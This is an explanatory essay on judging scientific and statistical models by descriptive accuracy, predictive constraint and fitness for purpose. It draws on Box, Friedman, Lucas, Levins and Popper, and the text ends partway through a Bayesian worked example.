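# How to Judge Whether a Model Is Useful: Accuracy, Constraint on Expectations, and Fitness for a Purpose

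## What it means to ask whether a model is useful

A model is a simplified stand-in for some part of the world, called its target. People use the model to draw conclusions about the target. A model can be a set of equations, a computer program, a scientific theory, an account in plain words or a bus timetable. Standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* include the Bohr model of the atom, the billiard-ball model of a gas and the scale model of a bridge.

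People praise models on different grounds. Descriptive accuracy means that a model describes its target correctly. Predictive constraint means that it rules out many possible outcomes or assigns them low probability. Adequacy for purpose means that it serves a stated use for stated users in stated circumstances. These grounds can conflict, and philosophers, statisticians and forecasters disagree about which should come first.

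Whatever grounds we use to judge a model, we cannot expect it to be complete. A small wooden car in a wind tunnel has the real car's shape but none of its steel. Bramley writes in the lecture slides *Seminar in Cognitive Modelling* that a model which predicted its target perfectly would be a clone or replica of it. Even a faithful model has to be interpreted carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of engineers who test a 1:100 model of a ship. They cannot multiply the water resistance they measure by a hundred to get the real ship's resistance, because the two are related in a complicated, nonlinear way.

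A model can omit details without being false, as when an astronomer describes only the planets' positions over time. Treating the planets as perfect spheres is an idealization, a falsehood introduced deliberately and for good reason. The textbook example is the frictionless plane. The distinction between omission and idealization is not always clear, since some philosophers hold that neglecting a factor that affects the outcome is already a falsehood.

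### George Box's remark

The best-known sentence on the subject is "All models are wrong but some are useful", which the British statistician George Box arrived at over two papers. In *Aspects of scientific method*, one part of a longer paper on science and statistics, Box (1976) used the words "since all models are wrong" twice in quick succession and drew a different lesson each time. One was that a scientist cannot reach a correct model by adding detail, so should look for a simple one. The other was that a scientist should watch for what is importantly wrong and let the rest go: "It is inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad."

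The software company SAS, in *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025), found the first half of the saying, and the sentiment of the whole, in Box's 1976 paper. The full sentence is a heading in his *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (1979). His example there is the ideal gas law, PV = RT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. No real gas obeys it exactly. Box wrote that there is no need to ask whether such a model is true, and that the only question of interest is "Is the model illuminating and useful?"

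Box, known for the slogan "all models are wrong", also showed that some wrong assumptions matter much more than others. He took the t-test, a standard procedure for judging whether two groups differ on average, and ran it on 1,000 pairs of samples whose true averages were the same. At the usual 5% threshold, the test should raise about 50 false alarms. The textbook derivation assumes that errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve, and statisticians had worked hard to find out what happens when they don't. In Box's trials this made little difference, with 54 false alarms for normal errors, 56 for a flat distribution and 47 for a very lopsided one. The derivation also assumes that errors are independent of one another. When Box made each error resemble the one before it, the count rose to between 105 and 125, and when he made neighbouring errors tend in opposite directions, it fell to between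 1 and 5. A rival test that doesn't assume a normal curve was affected in much the same way. Shuffling the observations at random between the groups brought the t-test's count back to between 48 and 63.

For false alarms in this test, then, wrongly assuming independence mattered far more than wrongly assuming a normal curve. Box described a regression from 1969 in which assuming independence misled three statisticians. They related 55 quarterly values of a British share index to car production six quarters earlier and commodity prices seven quarters earlier. Both relations looked overwhelmingly significant, and the three concluded that they had found leading indicators of share prices. The effects vanished once Box and a colleague allowed for the resemblance between neighbouring errors. The current share price gave much better forecasts than the regression did.

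Box never said what makes a model useful, and he seems to have meant several things. The share-price regression failed because it forecast badly. The t-test failed when its rate of false alarms no longer matched the advertised rate. He praised the gas law partly as an approximation and partly because its structure is informative, since it comes from a physical picture of how molecules behave. That second merit is closer to understanding than to forecasting. In a 2014 passage quoted in *Building Statistical Models* (Grogan-Kaylor, 2024), the statistician David Hand listed the aims of a statistical model as understanding something about the real world, predicting, choosing an action, making a decision, summarizing evidence, "and so on". A model can serve one of these aims well and another badly.

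Some statisticians reject the first half of the saying too. Mark van der Laan called it "complete nonsense" to state that all models are wrong, and wanted estimation to rest on a true statistical model. The statistician who replied to him in *In Response to 'Statistics as a Science, Not an Art'* (Amstat News, 2015) had met problems in which every model was wrong but simple ones with a few adjustable numbers were still useful. Both may be right. A model that assumes only that the observations are independent draws from some distribution could well be true, but it could be true because it rules out so little, a weakness that the word "wrong" does not describe.

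### Three statements about a bus

Suppose a village has one bus a day, which might come at any minute between 6:00 and 22:00, and today it comes at 8:14. A passenger who wants to catch it has three statements to go on. The first is "It comes some time today." The second is "It comes at 8:12." The third is a full and correct account of the depot's staffing: who drives on which days, who is on leave, and who covers for whom.

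| Statement | True? | What it rules out about the arrival time | Detail | Help to the passenger | Help to a depot manager with a sick driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some time today" | Yes | Only that no bus comes | None | Little | None |
| "At 8:12" | No, by two minutes | 959 of 960 minutes | Little | Great | Little |
| The staffing account | Yes | Almost nothing | A great deal | Little | Great |

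"8:12" ranks last for truth but first for how much it constrains expectations. In this case the passenger also ranks it first, because anyone at the stop by 8:11 catches the bus, while the manager prefers the staffing account.

A statement that rules out more can also be less useful to the passenger. If the bus had come at 8:09, "8:12" would have ruled out just as much, but a passenger who trusted it and arrived at 8:11 would have missed the bus. The vaguer statement "between 8:05 and 8:20" would have been more useful. A bus that comes later than predicted means a short wait, while one that comes earlier leaves the passenger without transport for the day. Judging a statement only by its truth and by how much it rules out misses this difference.

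The example also shows that "accurate", used as praise, can mean true, precise or detailed. "Some time today" is true, "8:12" is precise, and the staffing account is detailed. When "accurate" means precise, it refers to constraint. Two people who argue over which statement is the most accurate may not disagree about the bus. Calling a statement constraining is also incomplete unless one specifies what it constrains. The staffing account rules out a great many possible rosters but does not narrow down the arrival time.

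Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, treat the choice between a vague estimate and a precise one as a trade-off, because vague estimates are more likely to be right but tell the listener less. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) recount one of the experiments, in which respondents saw two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the right answer was 159. 90% judged the narrow range better, although only the wide one contains the right answer.

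Yaniv and Foster measure accuracy by dividing the error of an estimate by the width of its range. The normalized error is (t − m)/g, where t is the truth, m is the midpoint and g is the width. For "140–150" that is (159 − 145)/10, or 1.4. For "50–300" it is (159 − 175)/250, or about −0.06. The wide range is far more accurate on this measure, so something else must have influenced the respondents. The proposed explanation is that they were willing to accept some error in return for information.

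People who produce estimates also tend to favor informativeness over accuracy. When Yaniv and Foster asked 43 respondents for ranges they were 95% sure contained the answer, the ranges contained it 43% of the time. The median respondent would have had to make their ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95%. One reason may be that a listener can reward an informative answer at once, whereas the penalty for a false one arrives later, if at all.

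This doesn't settle what people should prefer, because the respondents judging the United Nations estimates had nothing at stake. Someone who used the estimate "140–150" to set out one chair for each member country would have been at least nine chairs short.

The economist Milton Friedman held that a model needs accurate predictions but not realistic assumptions, while his critics want its workings to be right as well. The philosopher Karl Popper, and later the rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that a model should constrain what we expect. The philosopher Wendy Parker judges a model by whether it is adequate for its purpose.

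### Fitting old data and predicting new data

The passenger could improve on all three statements by recording the arrival time on 20 consecutive weekday mornings. Suppose the times vary randomly around 8:12, with a standard deviation of three minutes and no other pattern.

Her simplest model uses the average of her recorded times as the expected time for every morning. That expected time is a free parameter, a number the modeller sets to match the data rather than fixing in advance. A model's fit is how closely its outputs match the data already in hand. Here the typical miss on the recorded mornings (the square root of the average squared miss) would be about 2.9 minutes.

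She could also give each morning of the four-week cycle its own expected time, with one for the first Monday, another for the first Tuesday, and so on. This model has 20 free parameters for 20 observations, so it fits perfectly. But over the next four weeks it would typically miss by 4.2 minutes, compared with 3.1 for the single average. It does worse because of overfitting, which means matching chance variation in the existing data in a way that makes predictions of new data less accurate.

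Behind these figures is a formula that Box used to argue for simple models. If a model has p free parameters and the modeller fits it to n observations whose errors have variance σ², then the average variance of the fitted values is

pσ²/n.

With σ² = 9 and n = 20, the variance from estimating the parameters is 0.45 for one parameter and 9 for twenty. The observation on a new morning has its own variance of 9, so the totals are 9.45 and 18, with square roots of about 3.1 and 4.2. When the number of parameters, p, equals n, each fitted value is the observation itself, so the model doesn't summarize the data.

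A model with more parameters is sometimes better. Suppose the Monday bus runs ten minutes later than the others. The single average now misses by about 5.0 minutes on new mornings, while a model with five parameters, one for each weekday, misses by 3.4. Even the model with twenty parameters, which still misses by 4.2, is more accurate than the single average. Box's argument for simplicity holds where the important aspects of the truth are simple, and the passenger cannot tell from the fit alone whether that is true of her bus.

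Knowledge of the target can sometimes reduce the number of parameters a model needs. Box imagined an experimenter who wants to predict the concentration flowing out of a stirred tank from the concentrations that flowed in earlier. A model with a separate coefficient for the current reading and each of the k readings before it has k + 1 parameters. The theory of mixing implies that the influence of past readings fades at a steady rate, and a model based on that theory needs only two.

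The number of parameters is only a rough guide to a model's flexibility. Bramley warns that a tight fit may come from a model's flexibility, and that penalties based on the number of parameters can break down. He cites Steven Piantadosi's 2018 paper "One parameter is always enough", which shows that a single number with enough decimal places can encode an entire data set. Bramley also separates three things a modeller might want to know: how well the model does with its parameters at their best settings, how well it does on average over all the settings that seemed possible beforehand, and how well it predicts further observations once it has been fitted to some. The twenty-parameter bus model fits perfectly at its best settings but predicts further observations poorly.

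Most models worth arguing over spread probability over many outcomes. The probabilities must total 100%, so a forecaster who raises one must lower others. If we read "some time today" as an even spread over 960 minutes, each minute gets about 0.1%, while "8:12" puts the full 100% on one minute. Based on her record, the passenger might put 20% on 8:12, 15% each on 8:11 and 8:13, 10% each on 8:10 and 8:14, and spread the remaining 30% over the rest of the day. The bus came at 8:14. Her forecast had given that minute 96 times the probability that the even spread gave it, while "8:12", taken literally, had given it none.

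## Accuracy about outputs and accuracy about workings

Someone who calls a model accurate may mean that it matches its target's behaviour or that it matches its target's workings. Philosophers use the term "empirical adequacy" for agreement with what people can observe. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2017), in *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, had trouble finding a definition in the literature and settled on a loose one, under which a theory is empirically adequate when its claims about observable phenomena, or most of them, or the central ones, are at least roughly correct. Representational accuracy is agreement between a model's parts and workings and those of its target. A model can have either kind of accuracy without the other. Detail guarantees neither, and a description can be very accurate in both ways and still be too detailed for anyone to use.

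### Eclipses, earthquakes and atoms

Maya astronomers could warn of eclipses without knowing what causes them. The Dresden Codex, a surviving Maya book, contains a table of 69 new moons spread over 405 lunar months, or about 33 years. Justeson and Lowry argue in *The design and reconstructible history of the Mayan eclipse table* (2025) that calendar specialists worked it out by counting days. A solar eclipse can happen only at a new moon that falls near one of the points where the moon's path crosses the sun's, and the sun reaches such a point every 173.3 days. Six lunar months last about 177.2 days, so a list of every sixth new moon drifts away from the times when eclipses are possible. The compilers corrected for this by sometimes putting dates five months apart instead of six. They meant 55 of the 69 dates as eclipse warnings.

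The table also needed a rule for restarting, because astronomers who began each new table at the last date of the old one would eventually have missed eclipses. Justeson and Lowry calculate that four restarts at month 358 for every one at month 223 would have left an error of about 45 minutes over 134 years. They conclude that tables restarted this way could have anticipated every solar eclipse noticeable in Maya territory for several centuries. This is a reconstruction of what the procedure could achieve, and we have no tally of the warnings Maya astronomers actually gave.

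Most of the warnings would have been false alarms. Justeson and Lowry count 145 noticeable eclipses in 9,695 months, or about six for each 405-month table, which contains 55 warnings. The table reliably identified the other 350 new moons as times when nobody needed to worry about an eclipse.

The blog post *All pretty models are wrong, but some ugly models are useful* (2025) contrasts this success with Maya cosmology, which had thirteen tiers of heaven, nine levels of underworld, and spirits that temporarily ate the sun or moon. The day counts used none of this, so the table's success was no evidence for the cosmology. In *The Character of Physical Law*, the physicist Richard Feynman imagined a young man suggesting to a Maya astronomer that balls of rock might be moving around up there. The astronomer asks how well this idea predicts eclipses, and because it doesn't predict them yet, he tells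 the young man to forget it. Anyone who judges ideas only by their present predictions has to agree with the astronomer.

Geologists can explain most large earthquakes but can't predict when they will happen. Their explanation since the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 has been elastic rebound: the two sides of a fault creep past each other, but friction holds them together where they meet, so the rock bends until the fault slips. As far as anyone can tell, this is right, but nobody can measure the stress and strength of the rock miles down to work out a date. In 1985 American seismologists did forecast a moderate earthquake at Parkfield, California, with a 95% chance that it would come by 1993. They based the date mainly on the spacing of earlier earthquakes there, which had come about 22 years apart on average. This method works for eclipses because they recur regularly, but the Parkfield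 earthquake didn't come until 2004.

A person weighing 70 kilograms contains roughly 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. A list of the atoms' positions and velocities, together with the laws of physics, would in principle predict that person's behavior better than any psychological theory could, even though the list would contain no wants or beliefs. But nobody could infer the list from watching the person, no computer could run the calculation, and no human could make sense of the result. Someone who wants to predict whether a friend will laugh at a joke does better with a rough idea of the friend's sense of humor.

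### Friedman's argument for unrealistic assumptions

The best-known case for judging models by their outputs alone comes from Milton Friedman, in a 1953 essay on the methodology of economics. Critics had complained that economists treat firms as perfectly informed maximizers of profit, when real businessmen are nothing of the kind. Friedman's reply has five premises:

1. The aim of a scientific theory is to predict things not yet observed, within the class of phenomena that the theory is meant to explain.
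2. No theory's assumptions describe reality completely, so we should ask only whether they are good enough approximations for the purpose.
3. The only way to find out whether they are good enough is to see whether the theory predicts well enough.
4. Inspecting the assumptions is therefore not a separate test of the theory.
5. An important theory explains a lot with a little. It leaves out nearly all the surrounding circumstances, so its assumptions will be false as descriptions.

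He concluded that critics who show an assumption to be false have achieved little until they produce a rival theory that predicts better over an equally wide range.

He supported the third premise with the law of falling bodies, s = ½gt², which holds exactly in a vacuum. Air at sea level exerts about 15 pounds of pressure per square inch, and whether that is close enough to zero depends on what is falling. The formula gives almost the right time for a compact ball falling from a roof, but not for a feather. We can't judge this from the number 15 alone, because the same pressure is 2,160 pounds per square foot or 0.0075 tons per square inch.

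Friedman suggested that we could predict where a tree's leaves are densest by supposing that each leaf seeks as much sunlight as possible, knows the relevant physics, and can move instantly to any free position. Leaves do none of this, yet they are generally denser on the south side, and less so where something shades that side. Similarly, he thought we could predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that the player knows the formulas for the best angles and can solve them instantly. We trust this prediction because a player who couldn't reach roughly the same result wouldn't be an expert. Friedman argued that we can also predict firms' behaviour by supposing that they maximize profits, because firms that fall far short of this lose money and tend to disappear, whatever their managers believe they are doing.

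The weak point is the word "only" in the third premise. Friedman mentioned that physicists have a more general theory that lets them calculate some of the effects the simple formula leaves out. An engineer who knows that theory can tell without a test that the formula will fail for a feather. The philosopher Daniel Hausman made the same objection in *Why Look Under the Hood?*, using the example of a used car. If we could test the car on every road we'll ever drive it on, we wouldn't need to inspect the engine. Since we can't, inspecting the engine is a way to learn things that a test drive doesn't show.

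The leaves illustrate this too. Suppose someone builds a high wall on the south side of a full-grown tree. Taken literally, Friedman's hypothesis implies that the leaves rearrange themselves at once. The ordinary explanation, that leaves grow where there is light, implies a slow change over months or years. The two hypotheses make the same predictions about undisturbed trees. Friedman preferred the ordinary explanation because it belongs to a more general theory with more implications that observation could contradict, but the theory has those additional implications because it describes how leaves really grow.

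The philosopher Alan Musgrave objected in 1981 that Friedman had failed to distinguish several kinds of assumption. A physicist who ignores the air may be making the true claim that its effect on this ball is too small to matter. Or the physicist may be restricting the formula to cases where the air has little effect, without claiming anything false about the world. On this view, many "unrealistic assumptions" are badly worded truths. Friedman came close to agreeing when he wrote that we can restate the formula without mentioning a vacuum.

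Friedman proposed judging whether a theory is accurate enough by comparing it with the best available rival and weighing any gain in accuracy against the resources needed to achieve it. An article in Mises Wire, whose publisher is an institute opposed to his method, wrongly complains that he had no way to say how accurate is accurate enough. The article makes a better objection using phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. By Friedman's standard, the case against phlogiston is just that its predictions weren't accurate enough, whereas most people would also object that nobody has ever found any phlogiston.

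Friedman may not have held the extreme view. Hoyningen-Huene (2017), in *Revisiting Friedman's F53*, argues that economists have seriously misread the essay and that several of its statements fit none of the usual readings.

### Van Fraassen and the realists

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made a related claim about the whole of science in *The Scientific Image* (1980). In his view, science aims at empirically adequate theories, and a scientist who accepts a theory need only believe what it implies about observable things. He called a thing observable if a person in the right place could perceive it without instruments. Jupiter's moons count because an astronaut could fly there and see them, but electrons don't. This standard is demanding in that a theory has to be right about every observable thing, including those that nobody will ever observe.

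Van Fraassen thought that a theory's claims about electrons are literally true or false, and that scientists can do their work without deciding which. Friedman, by contrast, was excusing false assumptions.

Realists reply that this leaves the success of science unexplained. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make that success a miracle. The argument is most persuasive when a theory predicts something that nobody built it to fit. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light to a competition in Paris. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that the theory implied a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow, which seemed absurd. François Arago did the experiment and saw the spot.

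Van Fraassen answered that theories compete and scientists discard the ones that fail, so we shouldn't be surprised that those we still have are successful. This explains why our present theories have good records, but not why a theory with a good record should go on to succeed somewhere new, as Fresnel's did. Friedman's point about firms has the same gap. If only firms that behave like profit-maximizers survive, we can expect the survivors to be well adapted to the conditions in which they survived, but we learn little about how they will respond to new ones.

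But Fresnel's success is awkward for realists, because he thought that light was a vibration in the ether, an invisible medium filling space, and physicists no longer believe in the ether. They kept the mathematics of waves. The philosopher John Worrall concluded in 1989 that we should trust the structure of successful theories more than their account of what the world consists of. If he is right, a theory's success is evidence that it has got something right about the workings, though it may be hard to tell at the time which part.

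### What happens when someone intervenes

The case for getting a model's workings right is clearest when someone uses the model to decide what to do. The economist Robert Lucas accepted in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the large statistical models of his day were good at short-term forecasting, but he argued that this was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy.

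His simplest example concerns household spending. Suppose that people spend a fixed share, k, of what they regard as their permanent income, meaning the steady yearly amount worth as much to them as the income they actually expect. To estimate it, they have to guess at the future from the past. If their income varies in a certain regular way, the best guess is a weighted average of past incomes with the weights shrinking year by year, and their spending follows

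c_t = k(1 − β)y_t + kβ(1 − λ)(y_t + λy_{t−1} + λ²y_{t−2} + …).

Here c is spending, y is income, β is the weight people give to next year's money compared with this year's, and λ sets how slowly old incomes fade from the average. An economist could find this equation by trial and error, without knowing why it holds, and it would forecast well as long as incomes kept varying in the same way.

Suppose k = 0.9, β = 0.95 and λ = 0.6, and the government announces that everyone will get an extra $1,000. In one version the payment comes every year permanently, and in the other it comes only once.

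| Announced policy | Actual rise in first-year spending | Rise forecast by the old equation |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 every year | $900 | $387 |
| $1,000 once | $45 | $387 |

The equation gives the same answer in both cases because its only inputs are incomes that people have already received. People who hear the announcement, however, know whether the extra money is permanent. A permanent $1,000 a year raises their permanent income by the full amount, and they spend 90% of it at once. A single payment raises their permanent income by only $50. The forecast for the permanent policy improves with time, reaching $592 in the second year and $860 in the sixth, but Lucas showed that the error may never disappear if the supplement grows every year.

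Businesses pose the same problem. Economists had estimated how much investment a tax credit for new equipment would produce, treating the credit as permanent. But governments often use such credits to fight recessions, and then the whole point is that they are temporary. A company that buys a machine under a permanent credit gets it cheaply, but so will everyone next year, which lowers the machine's resale value. Under a temporary credit the company buys cheaply and next year owns a machine worth the full price. Lucas compared a credit that comes often but never lasts with a permanent one. The ratio of their effects on investment is

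(2 + r − δ)/(r + δ),

where r is the cost of capital and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. With r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15 the ratio is about 7. For a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one, it is about 4.5. These figures depend on his assumption that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected the second to be somewhat smaller with more realistic delays.

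His third case was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In Lucas's version, sellers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because they mistake part of the general rise for a better price for their own goods. Suppose output rises by 0.5% for every percentage point of unexpected inflation, so that it rises by 1% when people expect 2% inflation and get 4%. An economist who sees an apparently stable trade-off in past data advises the government to aim for 4% every year, but output falls back to its earlier level once people expect 4%.

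Friedman's standard can partly accommodate this. He allowed that a hypothesis may work for one class of phenomena and fail for another, so one could say that the old models failed at predicting responses to new policies. But a government wants to know that before it adopts a policy, and it could not have learned it from the models' forecasting record. Lucas could tell because he had a view, drawn partly from Friedman's work on spending, about why people spend and invest as they do.

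Lucas's argument doesn't show that the models economists built in response get the workings right. Those models also make false assumptions, such as that consumers are very well informed. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer reported in 2003 that some models with forward-looking behaviour were less stable across changes in monetary policy than older models without it. Models flexible enough to fit almost any past data also tend to do poorly in new settings, even when no policy has changed.

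### Explaining and predicting

If nobody is going to intervene, the model with the right workings can be the worse choice. The statistician Galit Shmueli, in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), distinguished explanatory modelling, which tests claims about causes, from predictive modelling, which aims at new observations. She argued that researchers often treat a good explanation as if it must also predict well. The average squared error of a prediction has three parts:

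error = noise + bias² + estimation variance.

Noise and estimation variance both appeared in the bus passenger's misses. Bias is how far off the model would be on average, however much data it had. Someone who wants an explanation tries to remove bias, while someone who wants predictions cares only about total error and may accept some bias to reduce variance.

The village bus shows how this can happen. With 20 recorded mornings and a Monday bus ten minutes later than the others, a separate expected time for each weekday predicted better than a single average. Suppose the Monday bus runs only one minute later. The weekday model still has the right structure and still typically misses by 3.4 minutes on new mornings, but the single average, though false, now misses by only 3.1. The passenger would need 225 recorded mornings before the weekday model predicted as well as the single average. With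 only 20, the Monday bus would have to run about 3.4 minutes later than the others before a separate time for each day was worth having.

Shmueli listed the conditions that favour the false model: noisy data, small true effects, small samples, and causes that vary together and so are hard to separate. Social scientists often work under all of these at once. But the false model still can't help a bus company find out whether something delays its drivers on Mondays.

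### When more accuracy makes a model worse

Biologists have argued about a wider version of this trade-off since 1966, when the ecologist Richard Levins published *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. He argued that a faithful model of an ecosystem, with an equation for every species and every influence, would have too many quantities to measure, some of which would take a lifetime each. Nobody could solve the equations, and even if somebody did, the solution would be too long to mean anything to a human reader.

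So modellers have to give something up. Levins named three things they want: generality (covering many systems), realism (representing the causes at work) and precision (exact numerical output). Fisheries scientists gave up generality for detailed models of particular stocks. Others gave up realism and used simple equations that ignored most of biology. Levins preferred to give up precision and settle for conclusions such as "this will increase".

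An old pair of equations for predators and prey shows what such a conclusion can be worth. If V is the number of prey and P the number of predators, then

dV/dt = rV − aVP and dP/dt = baVP − mP,

where r is the prey's growth rate, m is the predators' death rate, and a and b describe how predators catch prey and turn them into offspring. The populations average V = m/(ab) and P = r/a. Now let boats catch both kinds of fish at a rate f. The averages become (m + f)/(ab) and (r − f)/a, so moderate fishing leaves more prey and fewer predators. The mathematician Vito Volterra used this to explain why predators had made up a larger share of Adriatic catches during the First World War, when there was less fishing.

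The equations leave out age, weather, disease and hiding places, so their numerical predictions are unreliable. Levins's test for a result from such a model was to build other models with different false assumptions and see whether they gave the same result. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. The test works only if the false assumptions are independent. If every model left out the same important factor, their agreement would not show that the result was true.

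Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, argued that the three qualities can't always vary independently, so there can be no necessary trade-off. For example, adding a term for overcrowding to a model of unlimited population growth makes the model cover more cases and more realistic, while its numbers stay just as exact. Levins answered that he had described tendencies among modellers, and had never meant his three strategies as a complete classification of models. His defenders add that the trade-off comes from human limits. Someone has to estimate the overcrowding term, and with poor data, including it can make predictions worse. In *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006), Michael Weisberg reads Levins as mainly defending the use of several idealized models of the same thing, which doesn't require the trade-off to hold in every case.

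Box's example of a useful wrong model, the ideal gas law PV = RT, treats molecules as points that take up no room and don't attract one another. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals corrected for both:

(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT.

The constant b allows for the molecules' size and a for their attraction. For carbon dioxide at 0°C, when one mole fills 22.4 litres, the corrected pressure is only about half a percent below the ideal one. When the same gas is compressed into one litre, the ideal law gives 22.4 atmospheres and the corrected equation gives 19.8, so the ideal figure is about 13% too high. The false assumption works in a thin gas because it is nearly true there, since the molecules are tiny compared with the space between them and spend little time close together. It also gives an equation that a student can use and that has the same form for every gas.

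The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls idealizations that improve our understanding "felicitous falsehoods." As Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright explain her view, an idealized model displays a feature it shares with its target, and the complications in a more accurate model would hide that feature. On this account, someone who replaced the ideal gas law with a table of corrections for each gas might lose sight of what gases have in common.

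Angela Potochnik goes further in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), describing idealization as "rampant and unchecked". Scientists don't confine it to negligible factors, and they mostly don't plan to remove it later. Many causes act on anything worth studying, so a model that brings out one pattern has to misrepresent the rest, including very important factors. She concludes that the direct goal of science is understanding rather than truth. But she also thinks the patterns are real. A model of a pattern that didn't exist wouldn't give anyone understanding, so even an idealized model has to be right about something.

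### Can a model be useful and mostly wrong about observations?

Elgin and Potochnik are mainly concerned with accuracy about a model's workings. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright consider outputs, and deny that a good theory must get even most of its observable consequences right. They point out that van Fraassen allows scientists many practical aims but still singles out empirical adequacy as the aim of science, and they see no good reason for this. To them, insisting on empirical adequacy is like buying an expensive Swiss Army knife that cuts bread badly when all you want is to cut bread. Their cases differ in how much the falsehood contributes to the model's success.

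Ernest Rutherford pictured electrons circling a nucleus like planets. According to the physics of his day, such electrons would lose energy and spiral inward, and every atom would collapse in about a hundred-billionth of a second. This prediction is badly wrong, but schools still teach the model because it correctly places the positive charge in a small nucleus with the electrons outside. Teachers can also use it to show students how an atom could not possibly be. That second use depends on the false prediction, so I don't see how to credit it to the model's accuracy.

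Edward Prescott surveyed business cycle models in which all consumers are identical. Identical consumers have no reason to trade with each other, so the models imply that no trade occurs. The models may still be right about how total consumption and leisure rise and fall, and an economist who wants to compare policies by those totals can ignore their other implications.

In George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used car market, sellers know how good their cars are and buyers don't. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000, and buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does. If the price is $8,000, the cars on offer are worth $4,000 to their owners on average, so buyers will pay only $6,000. At that price, the owners of the better cars stop offering them, and buyers will pay only $4,500. This continues until nobody sells anything, although every sale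 would have benefited both sides. People do sell used cars, but the model is right about what unequal information would do if nothing opposed it, so it helps explain why dealers guard their reputations and why a disclosure law might work.

Thomas Schelling placed nickels and dimes on a checkerboard and moved a coin only when at least two-thirds of its neighbours were of the other kind. The coins still ended up in separate blocks. This shows that mild preferences can be enough to produce segregation, which few people had thought of. The conclusion is true of the coins, and it interests us because people plausibly have similar preferences. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright stress that the model makes no prediction about any actual city.

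The econometrician David Hendry recommends false models for forecasting parts of the economy where causes change quickly and unpredictably. These models leave out those causes and get much else wrong. But they adjust quickly after a change and rely on little that can go out of date, so their forecasts of the one quantity that matters soon recover.

In nearly all of these cases, the model is useful because of something it gets right, and the falsehood makes that easier to see or calculate. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright could accept this, since they grant that an acceptable theory must be right enough about the facts that matter for its job, a condition they call trivial. Heather Douglas, whom they criticize, wants scientists to correct an empirically inadequate theory as quickly as possible. They reply that looking for better theories takes time, money and talent, and that the extra truths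 may never be needed.

The condition is hard to check, even if it is trivial to state. A user has to know which facts the job depends on, and a model that is wrong about most things gives little help in identifying them. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright suggest trusting a theory where there is long experience of its giving good results, and otherwise building prototypes, leaving safety margins and checking repeatedly. This is good advice for building a bridge, but Lucas's forecasters also had years of good results, and those years didn't cover the case of a new policy. A government could try its tax credit in one region first, but firms that knew the trial would end in a year would respond as they do to a temporary credit.

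## Constraint on what one should expect

When a government tries a tax credit in one region, the trial tests its economists' model only if the model rules out some possible results. If the economists could use the model to explain a rise in investment, a fall and no change equally well, the trial would teach them nothing about the model.

### Laws as prohibitions

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959; first published in German in 1934) compared laws of nature to prohibitions. He restated the conservation of energy as "There is no perpetual motion machine". If scientists accepted a single report of such a machine, they would have to give up the law. No number of failed machines could prove the law, because nobody can search the whole universe.

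Popper defined a theory's empirical content as the class of its potential falsifiers, the statements of possible observations that would contradict it. A theory compatible with every possible observation has no empirical content, however much it seems to explain.

His example is four possible laws about orbits. The boldest is that all heavenly bodies on closed orbits move in circles. One can weaken it by restricting it to planets, by allowing ellipses as well as circles, or by doing both. Since a circle is a kind of ellipse, the weakest law, that planets move in ellipses, follows from each of the others. Any observation that refutes it therefore refutes them all. Neither of the two middle laws follows from the other. A planet on a stretched ellipse would refute the law that all planets move in circles, but not the law that all heavenly bodies on closed orbits move in ellipses. A moon on an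 egg-shaped orbit would refute the law about ellipses but not the one about planets.

Popper first compared theories by a method that works only when one theory rules out everything the other rules out, and more. He then added a second method, which ranks theories by how many observations it takes to refute them. He thought a single numerical scale for all statements would have to be partly arbitrary, though researchers have since devised measures for particular families of models.

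### Why bolder theories are less probable

Suppose that theory A entails theory B, as the law about circles entails the law about ellipses. If an observation contradicts B, then B is false, and so A is false too. A therefore forbids everything that B forbids, and perhaps more. But A can be true only if B is true, so

P(A) = P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

Adding content to a theory can lower its probability or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. This is also true of probabilities given the same evidence, so no evidence can make the expanded theory more probable than the original.

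Popper held that scientists should prefer the theories that they can test most severely, which are the ones with the most content, and keep them for as long as they survive the tests. He reasoned that someone who cared only about holding probable beliefs would do best with tautologies such as "It will rain tomorrow or it won't", which are certain but forbid nothing. He called a theory that had survived severe tests "corroborated", and denied that corroboration was a kind of probability. He also required theories to be consistent, because a self-contradictory theory forbids every possible observation and would otherwise count as having the most content.

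Bayesians treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives. They accept the inequality but don't think it counts against seeking probable theories. Before measuring anything, an astronomer might give a 10% chance that all planets move in circles, a 40% chance that they all move in ellipses but not all in circles, and a 50% chance that neither is true. A rough measurement then finds that one orbit looks circular. Suppose this result was certain under the first hypothesis, 40% likely under the second and 20% likely under the third. If a second measurement gives the same result with the same likelihoods, the probabilities change as follows.

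| Hypothesis | At the start | After one measurement | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All circles | 10% | 28% | 54% |
| All ellipses, circles included | 50% | 72% | 89% |
| All ellipses, but not all circles | 40% | 44% | 35% |

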